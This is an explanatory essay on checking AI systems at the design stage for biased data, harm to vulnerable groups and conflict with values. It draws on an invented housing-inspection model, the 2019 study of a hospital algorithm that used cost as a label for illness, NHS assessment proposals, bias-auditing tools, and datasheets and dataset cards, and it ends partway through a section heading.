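# Checking AI systems at the design stage for biased data, harm to vulnerable groups, and conflict with cultural values and rights

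## What a design-stage check asks

A design-stage check is a set of questions about an artificial intelligence (AI) project, asked before anyone builds the system, buys it or first uses it on real people. Many organisations record the answers in an impact assessment, a structured written review of how a planned system could affect people, usually built around a questionnaire. The questionnaires vary in length and wording, but three questions recur. What bias may the data hold? How could the system affect vulnerable people, meaning those more exposed to harm from its errors or less able to contest them? Does it fit the values and rights of the people it will serve? Public bodies have many projects to check. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government.

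An invented example shows what the answers can look like. A city owns 20,000 rented flats, and its housing office receives more reports of damp each winter than its inspectors can visit. The office wants a model to score every report so that inspectors can visit the highest-scoring flats first. The training data, from which the model would learn, would be ten years of past reports. Each report has the label "inspector found serious damp", which is the recorded outcome the model would learn to predict.

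On bias, the project team could give a useful answer by pointing out that most of the logged reports came through a phone app, that few tenants over seventy use the app, and that the office never logged their telephone calls. The team would then know to look for older tenants missing from the data, and what to do about it before training starts. An answer such as "The dataset is large, and we have removed ethnicity and age" is not useful, because almost any project could give it and nobody can act on it.

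In this system, an inspector cannot correct the score of a flat that no inspector visits, so the usual answer about vulnerable people, that a human makes the final decision, is empty. A team that had thought about it would describe the worst case, such as a baby with asthma who sleeps in a mouldy bedroom and whose parents are new to the country and afraid to bother their landlord. The team would also promise a visit within eight weeks for every report, whatever its score.

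To answer the third question, someone has to talk to tenants; writing "The system reflects the city's values" is not enough. Tenants may say that whoever has waited longest should go first, that they want a way to contest a low score, and that the city has no business looking at their medical records. The last of these conflicts with the aim of the second question, because medical records would help the office find the baby with asthma. A good answer describes this conflict and names the person who will settle it. Some rights belong to groups, and a form about individuals can miss them. The criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information*, part of the Australian government's guidance on AI, therefore cover harm to "the collective rights of cultural groups including First Nations peoples".

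The question of whether to build the system at all underlies all three. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to ask whether the task needs AI, and whether the model could hurt people even if it succeeds. The housing office, for example, might do better to hire three more inspectors than to build a model.

### Kinds of bias in data

"Biased data" covers several different faults, which need different repairs. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with two imagined colleagues. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other trains a model to pick job candidates from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to past applicants, and the model underrates women. He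 also adds more women to the data, but this changes nothing because the new examples carry the same skewed ratings.

The heart-attack model had representation bias, which occurs when a dataset has too few examples from some of the groups the system will be used on. ImageNet, a real dataset of 1.2 million labelled photographs, has the same bias. About 45% of its images come from the United States and 1% from China, and a model trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India.

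The hiring model had label bias, which arises when a label measures the intended thing less accurately for some groups than for others. For example, "diagnosed with the condition" is a poor label for "has the condition" if doctors miss the condition more often in women. Suresh and Guttag classify label bias as a form of measurement bias, which also includes faults in a model's inputs.

A diagnosis used in this way is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as a credit score stands in for creditworthiness. Designers can hardly avoid proxies, but a proxy causes problems when it tracks the real thing more closely for one group than for another, or when it brings in information the designers meant to leave out. For example, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so deleting the ethnicity column does little to remove ethnicity's influence.

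Historical bias is unfairness in past decisions or conditions that the data record accurately. An earlier version of the same paper, Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of an image search for "CEO" at a time when women led 5% of the largest American companies. Results with 5% women would have been accurate, but whether they would have been acceptable is a question of values that better measurement cannot answer. The definition in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also requires a value judgement, since it says historical bias exists where something relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not".

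Whether the data harms people also depends on how it is used. Suppose the city neglected one estate for decades, and its flats really are damper. The housing model would send more inspectors there, which the tenants might welcome. An insurer could use the same records to charge those tenants more.

A model can make two kinds of mistake, whatever the source. A false positive is a case it flags wrongly, such as a dry flat at the top of the inspection list. A false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't, such as a mouldy flat at the bottom. Which kind harms people depends on what happens to flagged cases. Here a flag brings help, so tenants are harmed by false negatives. In a system that flags people for fraud, false positives harm the innocent. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. If 100 of 1,000 reports concern serious damp, a model that never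 flags anything is 90% accurate but misses all 100. A reviewer therefore needs both error rates for each group, though people disagree about which rates should be equal across groups.

### The timing problem

While the damp model is still a plan, the office can change its label in an afternoon. Three winters later, change is expensive because the city has a contract and trained staff, and nobody remembers how the old procedure worked. Yet the city can't know which tenants waited too long until then. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, when they can't yet foresee its effects, but by the time they see those effects, it has become hard to change.

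In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compare the evidence available before and after a system's launch. Before launch, assessors have reports of similar systems, test results and records of how the designers worked. After launch, they can watch the system in use, interview people and measure what happened to them. Supporters of later assessment argue that the effects nobody could predict are likely to matter most. Watkins, Moss and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that early assessments may be most useful as a record, which later investigators will need to work out what went wrong.

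That seems too modest for many of the faults described above. Before anyone trains a model, a reviewer can see that telephone calls are missing from the housing office's log and that a label depends on how carefully an inspector looked. Smith and colleagues also note that decisions about the problem itself affect every later stage. The objection is stronger for predictions of how staff and tenants will behave once the scores exist, so those need a later check as well as an early one.

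### Who asks, and with what power

The person asking may be the developer, an internal reviewer such as a company lawyer or ethics officer, a government official, an outside expert, or someone whom the system will affect. Developers know the most about the system and can change it most easily, but they also have the strongest reasons to continue the project. Outsiders have fewer such reasons and usually less information. The asker's power matters most, and it has roughly three levels: advising, demanding changes, and stopping the project.

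*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021), by the same five researchers as the Watkins paper, makes the most thorough argument on this point. It takes its model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. One party gives an account of what it is doing, and a second party, the "forum", examines the account, passes judgement and can impose consequences. The paper argues that an assessment produces no accountability, however good its contents, unless a forum can order changes. Companies that commission human rights assessments of their own business commonly fill both roles, since they also decide which findings to act on. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues accept that self-study is better than no study, but they worry that an organisation that judges itself will gradually come to define what an adequate assessment is.

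Australia's federal government leaves most of the judging to the government bodies that use the systems. On 1 December 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency published a policy that makes impact assessments mandatory for the uses it covers and gives these bodies until 15 December 2026 to comply. The agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) warns them not to treat the tool as authorising a proposed use, since they remain responsible for the decision. A pilot had raised the possibility of central oversight for high-risk projects. According to the agency's *Context, data and rationale*, the pilot gave no strong evidence for such oversight, as participants reported only two high-risk assessments. Two cases are little evidence either way, and the count could be low because self-assessors tend to rate their own projects as safe.

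In some places, people outside a project have the power to stop it. A 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, requires the county's elected board to approve any new surveillance technology before officials may use it. Affected people are more often consulted than given a veto. Watkins and colleagues warn that consultation can become a show of concern, and can even reveal a community's vulnerabilities to people who want to harm it. Drawing on their experience of running an assessment, Young and Kneese (2025) write in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that such assessments rarely contain anything to compel an organisation to act, and cannot halt a system by themselves.

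### From environmental law to algorithms

The practice of writing down a project's effects before approving it comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for major actions that significantly affect the human environment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recounts that agencies had to reply formally to every public comment, even those outside their remit. Concern for the people living beside a new road or plant came much later, and only after public anger and lawsuits over environmental racism, followed by a presidential order. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from this history that how a process makes people answerable to each other matters more than what the report must contain.

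Governments and companies adapted the method to privacy, data protection and human rights. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. Early the next year, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), the AI Now Institute urged a New York City task force to consider something similar for every city agency. The institute published a full design that April.

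*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes a process for public agencies that starts before they buy a system. An agency first publishes its definition of an automated decision system, so that the public can see what the definition leaves out. It then discloses each system, assesses the likely effects on different communities, and plans how outside researchers will get access. After the public comments, people can challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. The paper includes this step to keep the assessment from becoming "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". It suggests repeating the process about every two years.

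The 2018 design was also meant to cover systems that agencies use without buying. The data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed it, the city let the contract lapse. Canada's government soon adopted its own questionnaire. A 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required large companies to assess their systems, but it would have let them keep the results private and so avoid most of the scrutiny that the 2018 design relied on.

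### Impacts and harms

Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an impact is whatever the assessors set out to measure. Institutions act on what they can record and compare, so an assessor picks a measurable change, estimates it with and without the project, and calls the difference an impact. For a factory beside a river, this might be the expected rise in pollutants. The harms are the illness, the spoiled crops and the lost swimming place, and the assessment may measure none of them. The impact is a proxy for harm and can fail in the same ways as a biased label.

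*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, uses hiring to distinguish impacts from harms. Unequal error rates for men and women are an impact, and unfair exclusion from a job is the harm. The report adds that a system can do harm even when it works exactly as specified. For example, face recognition that never made a mistake could still frighten people away from a protest, and error rates would not measure that harm.

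The 2021 paper describes how Facebook hired a consultancy in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The consultants found an "actual impact" on the right to security, among others, because the company might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. They did not mention the roughly 650,000 Rohingya who had fled to Bangladesh, in a conflict where critics accused Facebook of playing a key role. Together with public pressure, the report led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, but it came too late to prevent the harm.

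Grading scales can understate serious harm to a few people. In the Digital Transformation Agency's scale for unfair discrimination, "minor" means limited instances that affect a small number of individuals, while "severe" means pervasive discrimination across much of the population, with public outrage and possible legal action. The grade depends largely on how many people are affected, so an assessor could give a low grade to a decision that ruins one family.

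Assessors still need to measure harms. An office has to compare them before it fully understands each one, or it would never inspect a flat. The paper recommends that assessors begin with the harms and let affected people and several kinds of experts help choose the measures. The obvious measure for the damp model, the difference in average waiting time between estates, can miss harm. The office could bring that difference to zero by making everyone wait nine weeks, and the baby with asthma would be no better off.

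### Four tests of success

A check can succeed in four senses. The first is that someone completed it before the decision it was supposed to inform, and people who call a check a success often mean only this. A dated, published form is enough to show it.

The second is whether the answers were accurate, which someone has to check against the data, the contract or the system's later behaviour.

The third is whether the check changed the design, for example by leading to a different label, a dropped feature, or a cancelled purchase. The check's effect is hard to judge, because a newspaper story or a budget cut may have caused the change, and a sound project may have needed none. Watkins and colleagues point out that an assessment only supplies information, and somebody else has to use it to reduce the harms it identifies.

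The fourth test, whether outcomes improved for people, calls for a different kind of study. The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* defines impact evaluation as a systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why a measure achieved its intended effects. It leaves technical tests of models and training data to other guidance. For the damp model, an impact evaluation would mean following tenants' homes and health through a winter or two and comparing them with similar tenants whose reports were handled under the old procedure. The OECD reports that governments have difficulty measuring the effects of AI, which limits their decisions and contributes to a proliferation of pilot projects that seldom expand. Even if the housing office completed its form on time, answered it honestly and fixed its data, the same families could still be left waiting because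 the office had no money for the extra visits.

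## A hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness

In the 2010s, many American hospitals and insurers ran care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. A team of nurses coordinated each patient's treatment, and patients could get extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places were expensive, so health systems bought software that scored all their patients and gave priority to those with the highest scores. The industry estimated that such tools were used on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

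In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The disparity arose because the algorithm used cost as its label for illness.

### Why spending stood in for illness

The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. Hospital databases don't record need directly, so the manufacturer trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It excluded race from the model's inputs, which were the age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs listed in the previous year's insurance claims.

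Spending was a reasonable measure of illness to choose, because sick people generally use more care, insurers record every payment, and the programmes existed partly to save money. It was also common practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools.

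A health system wants to assign its nurses to the patients who would benefit most, but that benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can see how the same patient would have done without a nurse. Health systems therefore also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. This made the algorithm's label, cost, a proxy for illness, which was itself a proxy for benefit.

### Equal spending, unequal illness

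Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later medical records, all from one large academic hospital. Their main sample covered 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

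The researchers tested whether a score meant the same thing for both groups. For an outcome Y and a risk score R, the test requires that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

or in words, that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. They ran the test with two different outcomes. With spending as Y, the algorithm roughly passed. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. With illness as Y, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier research associates a gap in diabetes severity of the size they found with a 30% difference in death rates.

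Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain these differences. The paper points to problems with transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust of doctors. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Given these spending differences, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate illness in Black patients.

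To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a healthier White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next pair would have been equally ill. The proportion of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure, which news reports often repeat, is probably higher than any working model would produce. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have had to predict, and it never gave a place to a sick White patient below the threshold.

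Doctors had the final say for most patients, but this did little to reduce the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health, whatever their score, would have given 29.2%.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

Ruth and Denise are invented patients. Both are 58 and have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Ruth lives ten minutes from the hospital and sees a kidney specialist every three months. Her insurer paid $9,000 for her care last year. Denise works shifts without paid leave, and the clinic is two bus rides away. Last year she skipped her specialist appointments and went to the emergency room once, and her insurer paid $7,200.

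Suppose the hospital offers a nurse to everyone with predicted spending above $8,000. The model predicts that each woman will cost the same as she did last year, so Ruth gets a nurse and Denise doesn't. A year later, their bills match the predictions, so an accuracy report would show no error. If the manufacturer then retrains the model on the new bills, it will again predict low costs for patients like Denise. A model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions would have given both women a score of four, and the hospital would have had to choose between them on other grounds.

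A reviewer who checked whether the dataset was representative could have found no problem, because the data might have included patients like Denise in exact proportion to their numbers in the population. Adding ten thousand more of them would only have given the model stronger evidence that they cost less.

It is better to ask what the label measures, and for whom. Here it measures money spent on the care patients received. That tracks illness fairly closely for Ruth, who sees a doctor whenever she needs one, but it leaves out all the care Denise missed. A reviewer could have worked this out before launch, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs.

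Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend a method that would help a reviewer here. The team draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, including causes that the data don't record. In this case, one arrow would go from ethnicity to access to care, and another from access to spending. The diagram depends on what the team already knows about health care, so someone on the team has to know about patients like Denise.

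The choice of label also depends on how an organisation describes its problem. *Preventing Bias and Inequities* (2022), from the Duke-Margolis health policy institute at Duke University, lists inequitable framing of the problem as a source of bias separate from unrepresentative data. An interview in Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Understand and Fix Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Health Tools* (2022) uses missed appointments as an example. A clinic could predict which patients need transport, a reminder call or a video consultation, which would help both the patients and the clinic's finances.

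### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's records. They again left out race and changed only the label between models. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
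| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last, although both were trained on the same patients, so a shortage of Black patients in the data can't explain the difference. The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less spending, which matters to a health system whose main aim is to save money. Choosing between these labels means deciding what the programme is for, and a data scientist shouldn't have to make that decision alone.

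After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

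The researchers had no power to demand any of this, and the manufacturer could have ignored them. The 84% figure comes from stored records, so it shows that a better design was possible, but not whether more patients like Denise later got a nurse.

### Describing a dataset before anyone uses it

Since 2019, several groups in health care have tried to catch such faults earlier. STANDING Together (standards for data diversity, inclusivity and generalisability), an international initiative, focuses on what people should know about a dataset before they build on it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) presents its 29 recommendations. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), the initiative used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and reconsider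 after seeing the group's views. It also consulted the public and interviewed people in several countries.

Eighteen of the items in STANDING Together's *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* cover how people who compile datasets should document them, and the rest cover the use of those datasets. The first item asks for a plain-language summary that includes the data's origin. The initiative wants its recommendations to start an inquiry and warns against treating them as a checklist. It also asks readers to value an open account of a dataset's limitations and to count the lack of one as a limitation. This is sensible, because otherwise the datasets with the most candid documentation would look the worst.

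A hospital would have learned from a summary of this kind that the care-management data came from insurance claims, and a careful reader might then have asked what claims leave out. But the person who compiles a dataset can't know every way others will use it. Payments are a good label for forecasting budgets but a misleading one for forecasting illness, so the developer who chooses the label still has to justify it.

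The recommendations are not binding, and the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI* promises benefits to patients only if developers and others follow them. Researchers were still asking for more openness in 2026, when Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* described a review of demographic reporting for commercial radiology AI. The review's first author, Shannon Walston, called for thorough reporting and validation of the products, and wanted everyone from researchers to regulators to work on the problem.

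### A committee that could withhold the data

The National Health Service (NHS) in England planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of medical scans that companies and universities could apply to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, proposed in *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) that applicants get no images until they had completed an impact assessment.

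An applicant team would first describe the system's purpose, its intended use, the people it would affect and what could go wrong. A data access committee would read these answers and decide which teams could continue. Those teams would attend a workshop, where participants would question their account of the harms and benefits and perhaps find others. Each team would add the workshop's findings to its assessment, and the committee would then decide whether to grant access, based on the risks and the team's plans to address them. The completed assessment would go on a public website, and the team would revise it after any major change to the model.

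This design has the separate "forum" that Metcalf and colleagues consider necessary for accountability, and it needs no new law because the NHS controls data that developers want. The institute acknowledges that the committee can stop a project from using NHS data, but that a company with another source of images could carry on.

Workshop participants might have caught a fault like the cost label. A patient who has skipped a specialist appointment because of the journey knows why medical bills can understate illness. But the developers would first have to explain in plain words what their model predicts, and the proposed questions about purpose and consequences don't guarantee that they would.

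The NHS did start to use the assessment, in a trial that slides from the NHS AI Lab (2022) describe as running from spring 2022 and covering access to national medical images. NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* gives the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database as an example of the collections involved. The larger platform took longer. Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias* called it "proposed", and NHS England's *NCCID case study setting standards for testing artificial intelligence* said the Lab was aiming to develop it. None of these accounts reports how many teams completed an assessment, whether the committee refused anyone, or whether any team changed its design. They show that a trial began, but even one refused application would be stronger evidence that the assessment had an effect. The case also shows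 a weakness in tying a check to a planned database, because a committee can't withhold images until the database exists.

### Searching the data for shortcuts

Documents and committees depend on someone thinking of the right question. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have built a tool called G-AUDIT that finds some of the questions automatically. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

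The tool looks for shortcuts, which are features that help a model guess the label for reasons unrelated to medicine. ICT&health gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic treats mostly high-risk patients and often places a ruler beside the lesion, while the other sees far fewer cancers and uses a different camera. A model trained on both sets could learn to associate rulers with cancer, and would then do worse on a picture a patient takes at home. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that relied in a similar way on the marks clinicians draw on skin, and produced 40% more false positives when they were present.

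G-AUDIT gives two scores to every recorded attribute, such as age, sex, clinic or year. The first, utility, is the amount that knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. In its basic form this is the mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If cancer is equally common in pictures with and without a ruler, the ruler's utility is zero. If every picture with a ruler shows cancer and no other picture does, its utility is as high as possible.

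The second score, detectability, reflects whether a model could find the attribute in the data it will receive. For example, a model can't use a ruler that lies outside the picture. The tool trains a separate model to guess the attribute from the image, text or table, and tests it on records it hasn't seen. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a possible shortcut, but an expert has to judge it, because a genuine sign of disease would also score high on both.

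Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on three kinds of data:

- **Skin images.** In a public collection of 25,331 images, the attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of collection and the height and width of the original image. These probably reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. Traces of them remained even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.
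- **Clinical notes.** The task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients in 5,201 short extracts. For two of the three types of language, the clinical specialty revealed more about the label than the patient's race or sex did. A model could still treat groups differently through this shortcut, because all the gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the children's patients were Black.
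- **Intensive-care records.** The task was to predict deaths among 34,386 patient records. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which may reflect the habits of staff more than the patient's condition.

The researchers also estimated how much a shortcut could reduce a model's performance. They planted an artificial mark in the data, linked it to the label during training, and reversed the link in the test. They measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With links as strong as some of those in the real skin and intensive-care data, this probability dropped by about 0.2. That is a worst case, since a real link would seldom reverse completely. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), had reliably found nearly invisible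 marks that its developers planted in medical images.

G-AUDIT would probably have missed the fault in the care-management algorithm because it takes the label as given and looks for suspicious ways of predicting it. Run with race as the attribute and spending as the label, it would have measured how well race predicts spending, but neither of its scores compares spending with illness. It can also miss representation bias. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the skin images, so it gave almost no information about whether a lesion was malignant, but the collection could still contain too few pictures of dark skin for a model to work well on them.

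### When a better label is hard to get

A developer may accept all this but object that no better label exists, or that collecting one would cost too much. Health has no single exact measure. An insurer may have records of payments and diagnosis codes but no blood test results, and examining thousands of patients just to train a model could cost more than the model would save.

In the 2019 case, however, the data already contained better labels. The manufacturer was able to count active chronic conditions for 3.7 million patients once someone asked about them. Even with payment data alone, it could have predicted avoidable spending. At the hospital, predicting avoidable spending raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

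A team can also compare several labels on a small sample before it pays for a full set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, used a tool called AEquity to compare total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions as labels. The researchers needed only 1,024 records, 3% of the available data, to find the least biased label. This answers much of the objection about cost, if someone can obtain the better label for a thousand people.

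A better label can still be biased. Denise's heart failure counts as a chronic condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so a count of diagnoses will understate illness in people who seldom see doctors. The true gap may be wider than the measured gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions.

The objection is harder to answer when the records cover only the cases that officials chose to examine, as with labels taken from past fraud investigations. A team can then collect a small, careful sample, limit what the model may decide, or abandon the model. Kusner and Loftus argue that more data and automation are the wrong response to some problems.

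Most hospitals buy their algorithms, so they can't choose the label, but they can ask about it before signing a contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve poor communities. It also considers how this advice holds up as the US government narrows its own requirements, which leaves more of the checking to buyers. A hospital's bargaining power depends on what else is for sale. In the 2010s, predicting cost was the industry's standard approach, so a hospital that rejected one product for its label would have had trouble finding another without the same fault.

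## Checklists that developers fill in themselves

Researchers and companies have designed forms for developers to complete as they work. Some describe a dataset and others a whole system. These records matter because developers often use data that someone else collected years earlier for another purpose. If the collectors kept no records, a supplier can't tell a hospital, for example, what its training data leave out. The completed forms may not be reviewed, and any reviewers usually work for the same company as the developers.

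### Datasheets for datasets

Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet with each part, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the creators of every dataset write a similar document by answering a set of questions. They should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer each group when they reach that stage of the work. Other developers can then use the datasheet to decide whether the data suit their task.

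The questions fall into seven groups. The table shows a shortened question from each group, with answers that the fictional housing office might write about its log of damp reports.

| Group | One of its questions | The housing office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset? | To schedule repairs |
| Composition | Is it a sample of a larger set, and does it represent that set? | It is a sample, and a poor one. Most reports came through the phone app, and nobody logged telephone calls |
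| Collection | Did the people in it consent to the use of their data? | They knew they were reporting damp. Nobody mentioned a model |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did anyone keep the raw data? | Inspectors kept their notes, but the log says only "serious" or "not serious" |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Estimating how many older tenants have damp |
| Distribution | Will anyone outside the organisation receive it? | Yes, the software supplier |
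| Maintenance | Who maintains it? | Nobody has this job yet |

If the office reads the question about composition before the winter, it will notice the missing telephone calls and can tell staff to log them from then on, but if it first reads the question after ten winters, it can only warn the developers about the gap.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early draft had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which the teams tended to avoid. The researchers deleted it and put such questions alongside those about collecting and using the data. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. After comments from lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead, so that its creators would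 not have to make legal judgements.

Gebru and colleagues did not want software to complete the form, because they hoped that writing the answers would make people reconsider their plans. Others have since tried automation. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes a way to extract much of the same information, such as recommended uses and who gathered the data, from what a dataset's authors have already written. This could help someone comparing hundreds of datasets, but it would not help the housing office notice its missing telephone calls, because the method only extracts information that someone has already written down.

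Even a careful datasheet proves nothing about the data, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, so readers have to trust the developers who filled it in. Those developers have reasons to write little, because the work takes time and a candid answer could expose their employer to legal risk.

### What people write on dataset cards

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, offers a template for a shorter document called a dataset card. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets whose cards had content made up 31% of the total and accounted for 95% of downloads.

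Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86% had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of datasets with a card but no downloads. Creators may take more care when they expect many users, or users may prefer datasets with good cards. The data can't separate these explanations, but they show that most users get a dataset with some documentation.

The template's section on "Considerations for Using the Data" covers social impact, biases and other limitations. In the documentation for the 100 most downloaded datasets, it made up 2.1% of the text, while the sections describing the dataset and its structure made up 70%. This is probably because creators can describe their files in minutes, whereas writing a useful paragraph about bias takes research and may put users off.

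The examples that Yang and colleagues quote vary in usefulness. According to one card, women make up less than half of the speakers in most of the dataset's languages, so a developer knows what to test or collect. Another includes a warning that the social biases of the time "might be encountered in this dataset", which is true of almost any collection of old material. The researchers' program would count both as complete, because it checked only for the template's headings and some text after them. The 86% therefore shows that people completed the cards, but not that what they wrote was accurate or useful.

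Later research on companies gives a somewhat better picture. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, found that documentation had become more standardised since about 2023 and that some companies now count it towards their staff's performance targets. However, much of the newer documentation concerns what models produce, and several of the reviewed studies recommend better records of early choices, such as which dataset to use. Standards still differ between teams, it is often unclear who is responsible for the documents, and models change faster than people can update them.

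### Data gathered from the whole web

Developers train large language models on text from an enormous number of web pages, and many of the datasheet's questions don't suit such data. Questions about whether people were notified, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw their consent make sense only if the collector could have contacted them. For text copied from the web, the answer is "no" for nearly everyone in it, and the dataset's creator can do little about that except discard the data.

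Gebru and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. Creators often need to know who is in a dataset before they can tell whether it treats a group badly, but they can't ask people whose web pages were scraped for their age or ethnicity. Figures for the whole population sometimes help, though nobody has them for everyone who has written on a web page. They do exist for Enron's workforce, which helps with the Enron emails, a well-known research dataset that lacks demographic details for each employee.

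The question about unsuitable tasks is also harder to answer for general-purpose models. The housing office can list a few tasks its log is unsuitable for, but people use these models for almost anything. Most companies that build products on such a model did not train it and know little about its data. Deng and colleagues also point out that the model's developer may never see how customers use those products. One study they reviewed calls this limit on what each company can see an "accountability horizon".

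A developer can still answer some questions about a web dataset, such as how many languages it contains, which years it covers, and which sites and words the filters removed. From those answers, a buyer in Nairobi, for example, could learn how much Swahili the model was trained on, but not whether the text describes Kenyans fairly.

### A fairness checklist designed with practitioners

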